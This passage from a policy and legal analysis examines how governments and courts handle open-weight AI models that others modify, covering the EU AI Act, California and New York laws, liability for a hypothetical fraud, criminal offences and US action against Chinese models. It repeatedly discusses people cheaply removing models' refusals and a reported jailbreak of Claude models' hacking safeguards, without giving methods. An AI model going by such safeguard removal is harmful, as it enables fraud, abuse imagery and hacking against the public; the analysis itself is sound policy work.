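Alternatively, governments could require the original developer to reduce the risks from later changes. The developer could leave a safety margin when assessing the model, restrict what customers may change, or screen customers before letting them modify it. This builds on what some developers already do and keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. They also point out that if a law forbade only original developers from training on certain dangerous data, a developer could get around it by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

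The least intrusive option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how compensation law applies, without adding binding rules. Guidance could advise modifiers to update a model's documentation, report incidents and assess the risks if they suspect they have increased them. It would be quick to introduce and could later become the basis for regulation, but it would have no effect on people who remove safeguards on purpose.

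Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties for original developers while monitoring whether modified models cause harm. If binding rules for modifiers prove necessary, they suggest covering only changes to models that are already regulated. Modifiers would have duties if they knowingly made a significant change to a model's safeguards, or if there was another reason to believe their change could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register and then show that the risk was acceptable or that new precautions had made it so.

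This proposal is better suited to tampering than the EU's threshold because it takes account of what the modifier did. It would cover a company that deliberately removed a model's refusals, even if the work took ten minutes. The company could still argue that the altered model was harmless or confined to a secure laboratory.

However, requiring the original model to be regulated already would leave out many altered copies. If only models above the systemic-risk threshold counted as regulated, the law would miss most small language models and probably the older image models that people use to make abusive images. Enforcement would also be hard. 10a Labs found over a thousand accounts that had published original models without refusals, and a regulator would have to find out who owned each account. Security researchers would probably register, but people with worse intentions could upload under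 false names. Hosting platforms could help by asking for proof of registration, but Williams and colleagues leave platforms' duties to future research.

A recent amendment to the EU AI Act bans the supply of AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It also bans systems that lack reasonable safety measures against this, and the use of AI systems to create such images. The ban applies regardless of how much computing was used to alter a model, so it would cover someone who turned an altered image model into a "nudifier" app.

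The rule applies to AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a file of weights that needs other software to run. It is also unclear whether a safeguard counts as reasonable if anyone who downloads the system can remove it. A strict answer would make open image systems very hard to supply legally in the EU, while a lenient one would let developers rely on filters they know people will switch off.

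### California's SB 1047 and later state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers responsible for many derivatives of their models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological weapons. They would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that harm done by a derivative could be traced to that derivative.

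Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. With less computing, the result would have remained a derivative of the original. The EU's one-third rule gives a similar threshold for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU rule, SB 1047 expressly extended the original developer's duty of care to derivatives below the threshold.

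The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. Many supporters of open models opposed it because a developer can't control what strangers do with its weights. A developer could have cited thorough worst-case tests in its defence. But if those tests showed that cheap fine-tuning made the model capable of critical harm, publishing the weights would have been hard to defend. So the bill could have prevented some open releases even though it didn't ban open releases outright.

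SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down. As introduced in February 2024, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on any computer in a person's custody or control. Open-weight developers feared that they would be responsible for copies they couldn't reach. A developer can't switch off every copy after publishing the weights, so such a duty would in effect have prohibited open release. The legislature narrowed the definition to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which made the duty feasible but left out copies that other people held.

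Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it mainly requires transparency and includes no shutdown duty. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

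SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a developer can't avoid the reporting duties by publishing the weights. A large developer must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Modifiers appear to be covered only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, which excludes almost everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't expressly require the original developer to take reasonable care over derivatives made by others.

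New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, which emphasizes published safety plans and incident reports.

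### China's rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangers specific to advanced models. The Measures impose duties on companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. For example, a company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded Qwen model has to stop it from producing illegal content and act against customers who use it to break the law. Someone who runs the same model privately has no such duties because they are not offering a public service.

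The Measures therefore put responsibility on the companies that can see how people use a model. They do much less to make developers consider what others might do with published weights.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that open-source communities and developers of open-source models work together more closely, disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify their security obligations, according to Tse and colleagues. TC260 also publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

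### What hosting platforms must do

Because the AI Act doesn't treat a platform as the provider of models that others upload, the platform's duties in the EU come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which applies to companies that store content for their users. These companies must give people a way to report illegal content, decide on reports carefully and tell uploaders why they removed the content. A platform can become liable if it knows that content is illegal and doesn't promptly remove it. But the law bars governments from imposing a general duty to search everything people upload.

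Models are harder to judge than abusive images, which are clearly illegal, because a language model that never refuses requests may be legal to possess and share. A report gives the platform knowledge of illegality only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, which is seldom possible for a file of weights with an uninformative name. The Digital Services Act can therefore help to remove models that are themselves illegal or openly advertised for illegal purposes, but not models that are merely dangerous.

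The Take It Down Act of 2025, an American federal law, has a similar limit. It requires many platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown reports that they were published without consent. It covers AI-generated images but not the models that produced them. A woman could use it to have a deepfake removed, but the model trained on her face could remain available.

A standard under Australia's Online Safety Act applies to services that distribute AI models as well as services that generate content. It focuses on the most serious material, including child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, and requires platforms to have and enforce rules against such misuse. This requirement can apply to a model before anyone has used it to cause harm, unlike a duty to remove illegal images.

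### What is in force and what regulators have enforced

Several of these rules are too recent for regulators to have had much opportunity to enforce them:

| Rule | Who must comply | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting platforms | February 2024 |
| Australian online safety standard | Platforms that distribute models, among others | December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, models released from 2 August 2025 | Providers | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
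| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms with content from users | May 2026 |
| EU ban on systems for abusive sexual images | Suppliers and users of AI systems | 2 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models released before 2 August 2025 | Providers | 2 August 2027 |

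The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it is unlikely to start with fines. The AI Office has said that it relies mainly on discussions with companies and will use its formal powers if these are not enough, as the Future of Life Institute reported shortly before those powers took effect. Such discussions may change how a developer prepares its next release, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they did.

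The later deadline for older models matters because people still use and modify them. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to make the model comply with the Act, whereas gpt-oss came out three days after the cut-off and had to comply immediately. The European Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain older models where this is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

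California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is a modest sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although bad publicity might cost it more.

Australia provides the clearest example of a regulator changing how a platform treats models. In November 2025 the regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns that Australians were misusing models from the site. The new terms require uploaders to guard against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce them or risk a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. This gives the company a financial reason to act on reports of models used for such material, which it had not always done under its own policy.

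## Who is liable when a modified copy is misused?

When a regulator fines a company, the victims don't get the money. To get compensation, they usually have to sue somebody.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model. Someone using a false name removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered copy to a hosting platform. An inference provider sells access to that copy. A fraudster uses it to write messages that seem to come from a woman's bank, and she transfers her savings of $40,000 to him.

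The victim's claim against the fraudster is straightforward because he deceived her on purpose. But he may live abroad, be impossible to identify or have spent the money. Her lawyer will therefore consider claims against the developer, the modifier, the platform and the inference provider. Tse and colleagues regard it as unsettled who is responsible when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

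### What the victim has to prove

The usual claim against someone who caused harm unintentionally is negligence. In the United States and England, the woman would have to establish four things:

- **Duty of care:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- **Breach:** the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been.
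- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is close enough for the law to count.
- **Damage:** she suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Her biggest problem is the last of these. Courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the exceptions mostly involve people with a special relationship, such as an adviser and a client. She had no dealings with any of the four. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists this rule among the defences that may protect developers who release powerful models without safeguards. The rule would not bar her claim if someone had used the altered copy to injure her.

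Courts could relax the rule. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes a duty of care that covers economic and emotional harm when a model itself behaves much like a human wrongdoer. That might help the victim if the altered copy had run the whole scam as an agent, but probably not if it only improved the fraudster's wording.

### The developer

American courts generally hold that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care, but they make exceptions for ordinary business. A car dealer, for instance, doesn't have to check that a customer has a valid driving licence. Developers would like a similar exception for publishing a model. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to free them from all liability for misuse, but he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty. A general-purpose model can be misused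 in so many ways that its developer can't foresee them all or easily insure against them.

The removal of refusals is easy to foresee, since OpenAI predicted it in its model card for gpt-oss. A dispute would mainly concern what a reasonable developer should have done about it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts consider what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so even voluntary standards can carry legal weight. A developer that skipped tests for tampering could not excuse itself by pointing out that almost every other developer skips them too.

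The woman would also have to show that she would have kept her money if the developer had been more careful. If ten similar models were available, the fraudster could have used another one, or written the messages himself. Developers who justify a release by comparing their model with existing ones can use the same comparison as a defence in court. It is a strong defence against a claim over a few persuasive emails, but much weaker if the model could do something dangerous that no other public model could.

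Finally, the developer would argue that the fraudster's crime broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime by someone else ends a careless person's responsibility. But under a rule in the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, the crime does not break the chain if the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct negligent. In a 2008 case about a man who died from anthrax, the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse. Ramakrishnan cites that decision to argue that a developer could be liable for failing to protect dangerous weights from thieves.

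Liability is less clear when the developer deliberately published the weights. According to Nobel and colleagues, the developer can argue that it had given up all control, so it was not a close enough cause of the harm and could not have prevented it. Paradoxically, they note, the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. By contrast, a developer that keeps logs and runs internal safety tests creates evidence that a claimant can use against it.

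### The modifier, the platform and the provider

The modifier made the most obviously risky choice. But he could say that he removed the refusals for security researchers, or for people tired of a model that rejects harmless questions. The woman's claim against him would be much stronger if he had advertised the copy for scams, because he would then have helped the fraudster knowingly. She would still have to find him. An American court can order a platform to hand over account details, but these may lead only to a disposable email address. Even if she found him, he might be a student who couldn't pay $40,000.

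The platform would have the money to compensate her, but she would probably have to show that it knew the copy was meant for fraud, for example by showing that it had ignored specific complaints. Even then, the platform could argue that removing the copy would not have stopped the fraudster, who could have got it elsewhere. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating platforms as the publisher of information that others provide, but it is uncertain whether this covers a file of weights. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold platforms liable for foreseeable misuse that they could have prevented, but warn that this may discourage companies from hosting models at all.

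The inference provider is the most promising defendant after the fraudster. It ran the altered copy for him, it could have filtered his requests or closed his account, and its logs may prove which model he used. The victim would have to show that a reasonable provider would have noticed the fraud. That might be possible if he had requested thousands of messages in the name of the same bank, but very hard if he had asked for one polite letter about account security, which a real bank employee might also want. The rule on financial losses would still be an obstacle. If the fraudster had run the copy on his own computer, there would be no provider to sue.

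### Is a model a product?

Under product liability law, a victim may be able to win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. This advantage is smaller in the United States when the claim is about a defective design. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the 1998 edition of the *Restatement* moved such claims to a "risk-utility" test, which resembles negligence. The claimant usually has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. For an open-weight model, she might point to filtered training data as the safer design, but filtering works poorly against fraud, which requires no rare knowledge.

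American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that Character.AI's chatbot was a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court will not review that ruling. An appeals court in Missouri has treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. In California, a state judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue, while a federal judge accepted that some of the platforms' design features could be products. All of these companies were still running the software when the alleged harm occurred, so the rulings offer little guidance on a copy that a stranger has altered.

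Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it may not cover every openly released model. Ramakrishnan thinks it might cover a company that gives a model away to promote its other services, but almost certainly not a release without a commercial motive. He also warns against simply extending the law to everyone, because it normally covers the whole chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model could then be liable for a fault he knew nothing about.

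Cases about ordinary machines provide useful precedents for the removal of safeguards. In 1980 New York's highest court considered a plastic-moulding machine whose owner had cut a hole in the safety gate. It held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though the company knew that customers did this. But in a 1998 case about a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court accepted that a manufacturer might have to warn users about the danger of removing the guard. A warning would not help the robbed woman, who never saw the model. Some other states are more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable alterations, so the result might depend on where she sued.

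The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, let victims sue developers in federal court, and treat a company that substantially modifies a system as its developer. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that a criminal caused it.

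### The EU's new product rules

The EU has answered the basic question with its new Product Liability Directive. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model released earlier may therefore remain under the old rules, which date from 1985 and do not mention software. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments.

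Under the text published by Lexaris, a legal database, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and "mere source code" are not products. Model weights don't clearly fit any of these categories, but a court would probably treat them as software or a component of an AI system, since a computer runs them to produce answers.

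A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Somebody else's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if it contributed to the damage. That weakens the argument about the fraudster's crime, although the victim must still show that a defect contributed too.

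The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This exemption would protect a university that publishes a model, and probably a hobbyist who alters one, but it may not protect a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, even if users pay no money. A model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify as free and open-source software.

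Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the non-commercial author is not. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma praise the directive for this in *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of their article. A company can also become a manufacturer by putting its own name or trademark on a product, as DataGuidance explains. The inference provider in the example might therefore be liable for the altered copy as if it had made the copy itself.

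Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also becomes its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
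2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

This test suits tampering much better than the AI Act's threshold of a third of the original computing power, because it is based on the danger of a change rather than the effort behind it. But the first condition could work against developers that test their models for the worst case. Such a developer has foreseen that people will remove the refusals, so a court might decide that the removal was not a substantial modification and leave the developer responsible for the altered version. A developer that never considered the possibility might find it easier to blame the modifier. Courts could avoid rewarding this by asking what the developer should have foreseen, though the wording refers to what it did foresee in its assessment.

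None of this would return the woman's savings, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If the fraudster had also sent her malware that erased her family photographs, she might have a claim for the photographs.

### When making or holding a model is a crime

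Criminal law can apply before there is a victim, and prosecutors don't have to trace a particular loss to a particular copy. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 already covers some altered models. Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article", which includes software, commits an offence if they know it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend people to use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, or five for possessing an article for use in fraud.

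The fraudster would clearly be guilty under this law. The modifier would be guilty if he had trained the copy to imitate banks and sold it to scammers, but probably not if he had only removed its refusals and given it to the public. The platform and the provider would not be guilty unless prosecutors could prove knowledge or intention. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a broader rule for hacking tools, which makes it an offence to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime.

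The British government went further for models that produce child sexual abuse material. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted to create such material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The police would not have to find any images or prove that the suspect had used the model. Like other criminal offences, it can't apply to conduct from before it took effect, so prosecutors have to rely on the older laws against the images themselves in those cases.

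The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce abusive images, so it applies to an image model that someone has fine-tuned on abusive pictures but not to a general model that can produce them if asked. This protects the developers of ordinary models and most of the people who download them. It also means that a criminal can use a general model with its filters switched off without committing this offence, though any abusive image he makes is still illegal.

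Criminal offences can also deter useful research. To find out whether a model can produce abusive images, a tester may have to create some, which is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed amending the bill to give itself the power to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to carry out such tests. An independent researcher without approval would still face prosecution.

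A similar offence would be harder to write for language models that don't refuse harmful requests. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own a generator of child abuse images, but a language model without refusals may belong to a criminal, a security company or a novelist. Banning possession would criminalise thousands of harmless users, and the police could seldom detect those who do cause harm.

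### Who should bear the cost?

Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that whoever controls a decision should answer for it. In his view, the developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and the platform is responsible for information about a model's origin and its security checks. The company that builds a product is responsible for what the product can do, and the user is responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this with drunk driving, where the driver is responsible, but in many American states a bar can also be liable if it served someone who was visibly drunk.

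This is the fairest of the main proposals, because it doesn't punish people for things they couldn't prevent. It also gives inference providers a reason to use the powers they have, and it is unlikely to discourage research. It works badly when the person who controlled the important decision is anonymous or has no money. In the example, the modifier and the fraudster made the worst decisions, and the woman can't recover anything from either. Each of the four defendants can also blame the other three, and *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks that fine-tuning creates.

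Other scholars would hold developers liable when they could have foreseen the tampering. A developer is usually easy to identify, may be able to pay and is the only one that can act before the weights are public. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that a generous motive should not excuse a developer from taking care. Courts once exempted charities from liability because they did good work, but they have largely abandoned that idea, and Choi thinks the case for exempting open developers rests on the same mistake.

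The strictest version would make developers pay for harmful misuse whether or not they had been careless. Ramakrishnan argues persuasively against this with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for that, since the only way to avoid such claims would be to make the model a worse teacher. Developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage releases that do more good than harm.

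Liability for negligence avoids that problem, but it could discourage safety research inside companies. A developer that discovers a danger before release has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to look. For this reason, Ramakrishnan thinks liability can't replace regulation, and he wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers investigate. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. A start-up that releases a model which later helps kill thousands of people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

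Many supporters of open models would rather protect the developers from liability. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) favours exempting fully open-source systems that have no commercial purpose, but admits that openness may increase misuse. In their earlier draft, Nobel and colleagues argued that open developers should face no stricter standard than closed ones, and that liability should fall on organisations and not on individual contributors. They added that the law could also encourage open release by giving it special protection from liability, but they didn't specify the details. The strongest argument for protection is that a large company can treat lawsuits as a business expense, but a single lawsuit could end a small research project even if the project won. In the United States, developers may also have a constitutional argument, because courts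 have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, but it is disputed whether this extends to weights.

An exemption limited to non-commercial projects would protect most researchers while leaving companies such as Meta and Alibaba open to liability. But a modified copy is just as dangerous when the original came from an exempt project. If the developer is exempt and the modifier is anonymous, the victim can only seek compensation from a company that hosted the copy, and there is no such company when a fraudster runs it at home.

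The objections to developer liability are strongest for everyday fraud, where the model adds little and the developer could hardly have prevented the crime, and weakest when a model makes mass killing much easier and the developer knew this or avoided finding out. Courts could therefore limit developers' duty of care over misuse to severe physical harm that they could foresee, and expect more of inference providers in ordinary cases. So that developers don't avoid looking for dangers, a law could prevent honest safety tests from being used against them. Nobel and colleagues similarly suggest penalties for recklessly distributing high-risk components and legal protection for the transparency that audits require. They also want businesses that deploy a model to have a "duty to inquire", which would require them to review its documentation and known flaws as thoroughly as the risk warrants.

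The robbed woman may get the most practical help from her bank. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. She would not have to identify the fraudster, let alone prove which model he used or who had altered it. The scheme excludes international payments, and a bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. Because the banks pay the full reimbursement, the scheme gives no one in the AI supply chain a reason to be more careful.

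## What can one country do about weights released in another?

Courts and regulators can usually act only against people and companies within their reach. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, while many of the people who run and host them are elsewhere. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, according to the National Law Review. OpenRouter may overrepresent customers looking for low prices, but Alibaba's Qwen models were also the base of about 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

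American companies have built Chinese models into their products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of three such companies on 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's. Programmers who use Cursor may not know that its main model is built on a Chinese one.

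### Fable, Mythos and Kimi K3

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards on hacking.

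The order was an unpublished letter. It reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military-intelligence users, but it is debatable whether using a model through its developer's service counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Fable's users receive answers but not the weights.

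A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could still have withheld them. Afterwards, neither Moonshot nor any government could withdraw the copies. The US government had been able to cut off an American model in Europe almost at once, but it could not switch off a Chinese model on a computer in Texas.

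That difference also helps sell downloadable models, because each American shutdown gives foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that can't be shut off. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business, anywhere, could download it and run it on its own hardware. At that month's G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a sudden American shutdown would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

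*White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, also said the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, and that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disputed the claim about the chips. Fable had been available for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. That would have left little time for distillation, though a developer can use another model's answers late in training. Conclusive proof would have justified penalties against Moonshot, but it would not have brought back the weights.

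### What the US government considered

Two articles in The Decoder summarise reporting on the options. *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* draws on the New York Times, and *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* draws on Axios. The Times and Axios both relied heavily on unnamed sources.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Effect on copies already downloaded | What has happened |
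|---|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist | The Chinese developer and its American suppliers | None | Z.ai is listed; officials held back a listing of DeepSeek |
| Financial sanctions | The developer and anyone who does business with it | Probably little | Sanctions on five Chinese entities over trade secrets |
| Ban on cloud dealings | American cloud companies with the developer as a customer or partner | Little | Considered |
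| Security duties and liability for hosts | American platforms and inference providers | Could end hosted access, but not private use | Considered |
| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their contractors | Removal from the systems covered | In force for DeepSeek |

The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export law covers, such as advanced chips. This can make it harder for the listed company to train its next model, but it does not stop it from publishing one. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The House committees report that NIST considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

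Sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. They would affect a business that needs a commercial agreement with the developer, which some new Chinese licences require of large users. But someone who downloads free weights from a third party may never deal with the developer. The main American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover weights.

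A ban on cloud dealings with Moonshot has a similar gap. It could stop an American cloud company from renting machines to Moonshot or selling Moonshot's service, but the company could still run the public weights for other customers unless the ban also covered the models.

Duties on American hosts would go further, because the main hosting platform, Hugging Face, and many inference providers are American. A company that faced liability for a Chinese model might stop offering it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that vague warnings and regulatory risk could scare regulated businesses away from such models without a formal ban. He warned that if the risk drove away large cloud companies, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". Those providers might filter less and keep fewer records, which would make misuse harder to notice.

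### What it has done so far

The government's strongest measures apply to its own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, as well as other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, and to remove them from their systems. The order took effect on 24 July, but the department did not publish it until 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors must make reasonable inquiries and report any such product within three business days of identifying it. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar but narrower orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

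These orders apply to copies that people already have, but only in government systems and contract work. They also depend on tracing where a model came from. A contractor may not be able to tell that its supplier's model is a renamed derivative of DeepSeek, and the supplier may not know either.

Congress may extend the approach. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). That could exclude Cursor's main model. As of mid-October, a Senate committee had passed the bill and the full House had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate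 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply similar rules across the federal government.

Procurement rules mainly protect the buyer by reducing the risk that an agency relies on a model with hidden faults or sends data to China. The data risk is considerable with DeepSeek's app but much smaller when an agency runs the weights on its own machines. Neither risk has much to do with criminals who use Chinese models against other people.

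The House committees give an example from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own systems would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker was using their own copy.

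### Why the government held back

In June a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off, partly to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times reported that industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

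The other reason was opposition from American companies. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, which OpenAI and Anthropic urged on national-security grounds. The executives feared that these two companies, which keep their leading models closed, would use the dispute to entrench themselves before going public. The administration then shifted its attention to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" over the industry's future and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

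National-security officials have their strongest case on dependence. The House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products. They also believe that Beijing supports open releases to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

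The comparison has limits, because a phone company needs its supplier for repairs and updates, whereas a business that holds a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer disappears. But the business may still need the developer's next model to remain competitive, and hidden faults may be harder to find in weights than in ordinary software.

Developers of closed models have a plausible argument about misuse. The committees say that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and no one could then withdraw the modified model. OpenAI says that open and closed models both have a role and that progress in China is a reason for a national framework. But restrictions on cheap competitors would also help OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their motives.

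Open developers and their allies reply that restrictions would take useful tools from defenders while attackers kept theirs. More than 70 companies made this argument in the July letter, and Hugging Face's experience during the attack on its servers supports it. Huang defended open models in his first post on X, on 24 July. Nvidia also started an alliance for open security tools, which has grown to more than 230 members. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia profits when more people run models, since many of them need its chips. The argument about defenders is stronger against a ban on using Chinese models than against checks on the companies that host them.

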